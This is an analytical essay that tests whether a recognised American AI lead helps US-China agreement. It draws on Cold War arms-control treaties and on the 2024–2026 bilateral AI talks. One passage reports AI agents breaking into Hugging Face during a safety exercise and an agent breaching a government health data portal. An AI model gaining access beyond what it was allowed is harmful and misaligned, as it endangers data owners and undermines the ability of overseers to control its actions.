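The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II at nuclear parity, but the US Senate never approved it, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. START also set equal limits, but the Soviet Union dissolved five months after signing it. When the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010, limiting each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, Russia's economy was about a tenth the size of the American one. All three treaties were signed at nuclear parity, whereas McGuire's rule concerns overall parity.

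This ambiguity matters for AI because China is behind the United States in the technology but has nuclear weapons and the world's second-largest economy. In overall strength, it is much closer to the United States than Russia was in 2010. If agreement depends on parity in overall strength rather than in AI itself, the two countries may already be close enough.

The INF Treaty is McGuire's main example of a country conceding a race. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, while the United States eliminated 846 missiles and 283 launchers. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships and aircraft, where the United States was well ahead. McGuire argues that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the arms race, particularly as American missile defence and precision weapons improved.

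The unequal cuts are weak evidence of this, because when two countries eliminate a weapon, the one with more destroys more. The Soviet Union also got something it wanted, the removal of American missiles in West Germany that could reach its territory within minutes. The treaty still partly supports McGuire, because Moscow had rejected similar terms in 1981, before the United States deployed those missiles.

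Treaties that favour one side may not last. START II (1993) would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads, the core of Russia's nuclear forces. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in 2002, a day after the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty prohibited.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

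McGuire's rule covers agreements between two countries, so the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 falls outside it. The treaty is still a useful test because five unequal powers agreed to limit the most important weapon of their time. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 tons each.

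Japan's part in the agreement supports McGuire. Its navy was taking nearly a third of the government's budget, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, thought Japan could not outbuild the United States. Other Japanese admirals insisted on 70 percent of American tonnage. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

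American codebreakers led by Herbert Yardley read the Japanese delegation's telegrams during the talks. They learned that Tokyo would settle for 60 percent if it had to, so the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, could safely hold out for that figure. Japan had no comparable knowledge of the American position. This one-sided information probably improved the American terms, but it did not give the two governments a shared estimate of their strength.

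Britain and the United States are harder to reconcile with McGuire's claim that leaders do not give up an advantage. Britain's navy had been the largest for more than a century, but Britain accepted equality with the United States. The United States could have built the largest navy in the world, but gave up the chance because Congress did not want to pay for it. McGuire could reply that Britain had conceded a race against a richer country, but that does not explain why the United States stopped.

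The agreement lasted only as long as Japanese leaders accepted the reasoning behind it. Officers who had opposed the ratio gained influence, Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. China's acceptance of second place in AI could end the same way if new leaders came to power or a technical breakthrough improved its chances of catching up.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

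The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is openly unequal. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear states will negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

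West Germany, Japan and Sweden had the industry to build nuclear weapons but still joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contradicts the idea that countries accept such limits only after concluding that they have lost the arms race. American protection made a bomb less necessary for West Germany and Japan, and each member gained from its neighbours' restraint. India, Pakistan and Israel, which relied more on their own forces, never joined.

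In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* (2026), the host, interviewing McGuire, suggested that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might become a model for negotiating AI safety. It is a poor model for persuading China to accept permanent inferiority, because the treaty's non-nuclear members were not the superpowers' main rivals. But it could suit an agreement to keep dangerous AI from terrorists or smaller states. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together during the Cold War without settling which of them was stronger, because both would keep their weapons. Under a similar AI agreement, the United States and China would both be among the privileged countries.

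### What parity and a conceded race have in common

Blainey's condition for peace is that governments agree on their relative strength. They do at parity, when both think they are about equally strong, and after one concedes a race, when both think the same one is stronger. The balance of AI power today is unequal and disputed, and Blainey would also expect that to be the hardest situation to settle.

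The arms-control record gives less support to Blainey's case for preponderance, since the Cold War treaties that limited strategic forces mostly came when those forces were roughly equal. Equality may even have been easier to recognise than superiority once both sides could count launchers. But arms control is not the same as peace, and the two superpowers also avoided war in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the American lead was large and no treaty limited their arsenals.

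Negotiations can also produce a shared estimate. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, they exchanged agreed figures on their strategic forces, which Moscow had previously been unwilling to supply. If talks help rivals measure each other, it may be a mistake to wait for China to accept the American estimate before starting serious talks.

The treaties may also have depended on each side's ability to retaliate. Katzke and Futerman describe a 1990 joint statement in which the United States and the Soviet Union sought to remove incentives for a first nuclear strike by prioritizing weapons that would survive one. A country with such weapons can accept limits while it is behind, because its rival still cannot disarm it. Chinese strategists have a similar idea, "asymmetric strategic stability", which relies on keeping both powers vulnerable. This suggests that China might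 accept an American lead in AI if it were sure the lead would not threaten its nuclear forces, even if it still hoped to catch up.

### Other explanations for the treaties

Cost can explain some arms-control agreements even if neither side thought it had lost the race. The Soviet Union had more nuclear warheads than the United States in 1987, and it could probably have kept building missiles for years. Gorbachev may have stopped because the race was too expensive, especially after oil prices fell in 1986 and reduced Soviet export earnings. McGuire treats an unaffordable race as a lost one. But a government that thinks racing costs too much may still believe it could keep up, and Washington would need different arguments to convince a rival that the race is too expensive than to convince it that it can't keep up.

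Gorbachev's aims also differed from those of his predecessors, who had walked out of the missile talks in 1983 when American missiles began arriving in Western Europe. He took power in 1985, wanted to cut military spending so that he could reform the economy, and in January 1986 proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. At a summit with President Reagan in Reykjavik that October, he refused a deal unless the Americans limited their work on missile defence, but he dropped that condition for the INF missiles a few months later. American strength may have influenced these choices, but it had changed far less than the Soviet leadership had. Export controls cannot produce a similar change of leadership in China.

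After SALT I, Congress asked that no future treaty leave the United States with smaller intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union, so the equal limits in SALT II partly reflect what American senators would accept.

Improved verification is the rival explanation that matters most for AI. The United States began photographing the Soviet Union from space in 1960, and by the early 1970s both countries could count launchers by satellite. The Soviet Union reached parity in strategic missiles at about the same time, so the date of SALT I is not enough to determine which change made the freeze possible. The treaty's terms are better evidence, because they limited only what satellites could count. McGuire notes that the INF Treaty was the first major one to rely on binding, intrusive verification. If verification made these agreements possible, convincing China that it has lost would not be enough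 to reach one on AI, because AI models are harder to inspect safely than missiles.

### How much the record can prove

McGuire's article names eight agreements from the Cold War and later. All eight are between Washington and Moscow, and most built on earlier ones, so they are not eight independent tests. A list of successful treaties also cannot show how often parity failed to produce one. Some failed proposals, such as the Baruch Plan and Johnson's freeze, left records, but governments rarely propose terms they expect a rival to refuse, so the two countries never attempted many possible treaties.

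McGuire also partly infers the balance of strength from the treaties. He counts SALT I as parity by weighing the Soviet lead in launchers against the American lead in warheads, which the treaty did not limit. That is a reasonable judgement, but an analyst who compared enough categories of weapon could find parity in almost any treaty. A fair test of his argument, like one of Blainey's thesis, would need evidence of the balance from before the negotiations.

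China's refusal to join nuclear talks is a better test in one respect, because Chinese officials acknowledged that China was behind. Zhao (2020) put the active American stockpile at about 3,800 warheads, almost 12 times China's. The United States threatened to spend China "into oblivion" unless it joined arms-control talks, and senior American officials considered resuming nuclear tests to force it to negotiate.

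China refused to take part because its arsenal was so much smaller. According to GDN Online, Fu Cong, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said the American arsenal was about 20 times as large as China's. He said China would join the next day if the United States came down to its level. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the demand that it take part "neither realistic nor reasonable".

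Beijing also did not seem to think it would soon catch up. Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* reports that Beijing expects the United States to remain the superior nuclear power despite China's buildup. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* projects that China will have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade and that the United States will keep a large advantage. So China has been clearly behind and has expected to stay behind, yet it has built more weapons without negotiating limits on them.

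McGuire could answer that China never tried to match the American arsenal, since it needed only enough warheads to retaliate, and so had no race to concede. But a Chinese government that decided it could not overtake the United States in AI might likewise settle for models good enough for its economy and defence, and still refuse any treaty.

China may also be expanding its arsenal to change how Americans see the balance of power. According to *The Real Motives for China's Nuclear Expansion*, Beijing thinks nuclear weapons affect how an adversary sees relative power, and hopes a larger arsenal will make the United States more accommodating. A country that wants its rival to take it seriously has reason to respond to a show of superiority by displaying its own power.

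### Objections to convincing China that it has lost

Pressure could make China try harder. The state-run Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* argued in autumn 2026 that constraints on China would inevitably lead it to strengthen its own innovation. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but Ding has given a similar warning about Chinese chips. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* adds that export restrictions encourage alternative suppliers, which tend to persist.

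The United States reacted to apparent inferiority in the same way. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957, many Americans believed they were falling behind in missiles, and Washington spent more on rockets, science and education. It was not behind for long and made no concessions. McGuire can reply that a country that thinks its position is hopeless has less reason to try, as in the contest model in which the weaker side spends less. The danger is that before China reaches that conclusion, evidence that it is losing could persuade it to spend more.

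Chinese strategists also draw a lesson from the Cold War that conflicts with McGuire's. He reports that leading Chinese military writers describe arms control as a "struggle" by which great powers protect their advantages, and think Soviet concessions contributed to the USSR's decline. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall, a former head of AI strategy at the Pentagon, recalls that when he mentioned US-Soviet nuclear cooperation to a Chinese counterpart, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

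In *MAD problem* (2026), the nuclear-policy scholar Tong Zhao says Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The article connects this scepticism to the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the nineteenth century. Chinese leaders may therefore see the INF Treaty as an example to avoid, and a larger American lead could make them more suspicious of any terms Washington offers.

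Beall reaches a different conclusion about pressure. He writes that every Chinese counterpart he met complained about American policies such as export controls, then asked to shift the conversation from competition to managing risk. This is some evidence that pressure creates interest in talks. But people who want relief from export controls have reason to ask for talks even if they don't think the race is lost.

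In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) also favour leverage, but they argue that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to threaten to restrict trade in order to secure a mutual deal. If they are right, China would refuse the kind of settlement McGuire expects after a conceded race.

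Others doubt that China would keep such an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that China strongly prefers international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat while the United States obeys the rules. McGuire answers that a large enough lead would give Washington AI models that Beijing would fear because they could detect and punish violations. That would help enforce China's promises but leave China with no comparable way to enforce American ones.

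The most direct published reply to McGuire's May article is MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). They object to treating AI talks as arms control. They argue that each country should share its methods for testing models and reducing risks, and adopt safeguards out of self-interest, without asking for a concession in return. Their example is the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Each country would have kept that rule whatever the other did, so neither had to know who was ahead.

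## US-China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

The American and Chinese governments have been talking about AI since 2023, and American models have been ahead throughout. If a clear lead makes agreement easier, the talks should have gone better when the lead was larger or easier to see.

### Geneva and Peru, 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping approved the talks when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi seemed serious about a channel for AI emergencies, and the two governments sent delegations to Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the large American team arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. They turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back, so the American lead was already a Chinese grievance at these talks.

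Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought they were less convinced than Americans that AGI was near, and that loss of control therefore seemed remote to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that China is as uninterested in AGI as it claims. He says China is behind because it lacks computing power, not by choice.

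In Peru that November, Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan saw this as proof that the two countries could cooperate on AI. He urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue, but said it showed little interest. The American lead over Chinese models seems to have widened during 2025, but this did not lead the two governments to resume talks.

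### Mythos and the Beijing summit

The American attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the model's hacking ability increased concern at high levels in both countries. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this alarm had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Still, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said American policymakers had almost no interest in formal talks on governing AI because they saw a winner-take-all race.

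On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices. According to Avcioglu, Bessent said such discussions were possible "because we are in the lead".

Bessent did not say whether the US lead makes Washington or Beijing more willing to talk. Greater willingness on either side would not imply that China would accept limits on its own models. The United States was also ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks went badly, and in 2025, when the Trump administration did not want to talk, so the existence of a lead cannot explain why talks resumed in 2026.

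Bessent could answer that Mythos made the lead much more visible. Remler supports this, saying that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". Leaders of China's top laboratories had been pessimistic even before that. But Mythos also showed that AI could be dangerous to everyone, so the May summit cannot show whether that danger or the American lead mattered more.

### The September summit

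Little happened for the next four months. By July the governments had announced few details of the dialogue, and former American officials were arguing for holding it. Chow reported that Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, argued that talking to Chinese officials shows Washington how China's AI is progressing and where it is vulnerable. That information would matter more to a government unsure about its rival than to one certain of its lead.

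Positions had hardened by mid-September. Trump adviser David Sacks said on Fox News that China had already rejected slowing down and that, unlike in the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Associated Press reported that the Chinese foreign ministry responded to Amodei's call for a slower pace by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, which would serve nobody. A social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks would require the United States to first show that its safety rules bind its own companies.

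China has tried to involve many countries in AI governance. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. A bilateral deal on American terms would undercut that effort, regardless of which country led in AI.

A week before Xi's visit to Washington, Scott Kennedy, also of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* that the two sides were very unlikely to hold even one dialogue meeting beforehand. They held one at the last moment, during the eighth round of their trade consultations, and China's commerce ministry called it their "first dialogue" on AI, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only within the trade mechanism, since the two countries had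 already discussed AI in Geneva more than two years earlier. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the trade negotiations, also led this discussion, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

Trump and Xi then agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua announced the agreement on 26 September in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The White House added that both sides would now call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, though Xinhua continued to call it AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents the channel would cover.

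Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a hotline would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and assign technical staff to the job. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should hear quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

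McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries can achieve while China believes it can catch up. But he saw some value in talks that help both governments understand the risks.

### Shenzhen and the November round

Chinese negotiators had little time in September and expected to discuss specifics in November. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, the state-linked account that had set the condition before the summit, proposed three subjects. The first was how to classify risks, including what counts as a severe loss of control. The second was which incidents to report, how fast, and what happens if a government fails to report one. The third was placing AI in a wider framework that gives other countries a voice. On 10 November Bessent described the talks' purpose more modestly as guarding against shared risks and preventing misunderstandings, according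 to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

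The Chinese account was more general. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese account mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

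Bessent first described the understanding as human involvement in "any military decisions," then as a rule that no major operation should start without a person involved. Under the second, looser version, a commander could approve an operation and let software choose individual targets. Neither government has explained how it would apply the understanding or check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

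Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose rule. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an American command devoted to autonomous warfare (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

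It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, the photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. No outcome was publicly known by early December.

Other channels were easier to follow. A working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described the meeting a day later, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that the two militaries held talks on crisis communications in early November and on unsafe encounters at sea from 18 to 20 November. The AI round could have happened without publicity, but the governments had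 announced it two months in advance.

### Why the talks resumed

If a more visible American lead brought the two governments together, talks should follow jumps in American AI ability and slow down when Chinese models come closer. China should also concede more than the United States. The May summit fits this pattern because it came soon after Mythos. The quiet summer might fit too, since Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. But the two leaders produced their most specific results in the autumn, when the public gap was no wider and Moonshot's next model came within three points of the top of a leading index. China never made a one-sided concession. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions apply equally to both countries.

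Experts disagree about whether a clear US lead makes agreement easier. Before the September summit, Kyle Chan said in a Los Angeles Times article that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind. In the same article, Remler doubted that Beijing would see loss of control as a problem to negotiate over, especially when it felt at a disadvantage. Sullivan's account of the trap supports Remler's view. A recognised US lead can also make Americans warier, because some think China has won concessions by claiming to be behind, for example when it joined the World Trade Organization.

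Fear of losing control of AI better explains the subjects of the talks. In Geneva the Chinese delegates dismissed runaway AI as theoretical. By October 2026 a state-linked account was discussing how quickly governments should report an escaped model. In between, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia had said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo called this kind of unauthorised access a likely trigger for the new channel. Chan said Chinese officials were following the American incidents closely, and that Xi had listed loss of control as a risk in a July speech.

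The timing fits less well, since two months passed between the Hugging Face attack and the next AI meeting. Trump also called the dangers of AI a "hoax" in the same month that he agreed to the incident channel. Some of the Chinese fear is of the United States. In a September article, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that American models could turn weaknesses in Chinese software into weapons and threaten the country's political security. One American official said the article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government. A government with that worry might want a hotline, but it would also want stronger models of its own.

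Trade diplomacy explains the setting of the AI dialogue, which took place inside the trade consultations under the same two negotiators. Preparations for the November round went through the same mechanism. But if AI were mainly leverage in these consultations, China should have received something for its cooperation, such as tariff cuts or better chips. Washington had reportedly cleared sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to several Chinese companies by May, but Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Xi still endorsed human control of AI. The timing of the trade truce does not explain the talks either, because Trump and Xi reached it in October 2025, half a year before AI returned to the agenda.

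The AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so a dispute over tariffs could interrupt discussions of AI accidents. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, two days before the reported date of the AI round. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

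If personal politics drove the talks, announcements would come at summits, with vague terms and little work in between. The dates fit this closely, because the new commitments of 2026 all came when Trump met Xi, in May, September and November. The most striking of them appears only in Bessent's description. But Biden and Xi also approved the Geneva talks at one summit and made the nuclear agreement at another. Leaders' meetings seem to matter whoever the American president is, perhaps because officials need something to announce. The meetings do not explain why AI was on the agenda in 2026, when Trump's officials had ignored it the year before.

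Most plausibly, Mythos and the later incidents made both governments want to discuss AI, and the summits gave them dates for announcing something. The American lead may have made Trump more comfortable with talks, but it is hard to give it a larger role. The lead was at least as large in 2025, and his government changed its mind about talking more visibly than China's did.

### How far the agreements go

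The table lists what each meeting produced and how it compares with the four types of agreement, from an incident hotline to a division of the gains.

| Meeting | Result | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | none | none |
| Peru, November 2024 | no AI in nuclear command and control | statement of principle on use |
| Beijing, May 2026 | plan for talks and a protocol on best practices | shared practices, if the two sides write the protocol |
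| Washington, September 2026 | regular dialogue and an incident channel | incident hotline |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | unwritten understanding on human control of military decisions | statement of principle on use |

None of these results limits how capable a model either country may build, or how fast. The statements from Peru and Shenzhen concern what armed forces do with AI, and a government could comply with both while training the strongest models it can. When Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding in an interview, he said the United States "must stay ahead" and that the rule on human involvement had nothing to do with competition.

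Sacks's objection is also consistent with the list, since neither government needs to inspect the other to sign any of these agreements. But the list does not prove him right about limits, because neither side is known to have proposed any. Proposals for limits have come from outside the talks. Amodei told CBS that the two countries might eventually agree on a speed limit for AI progress, though he expected this to be very difficult. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, wants mutual monitoring to stop either country from building machines that improve themselves.

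Gilad Abiri suggested a smaller step in his Caixin column. Now that the governments have agreed to discuss risks, he wrote, they should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule could delay a release on safety grounds, so it would go further than the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described, but it would not limit what a laboratory may build. The next occasion to raise it is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).
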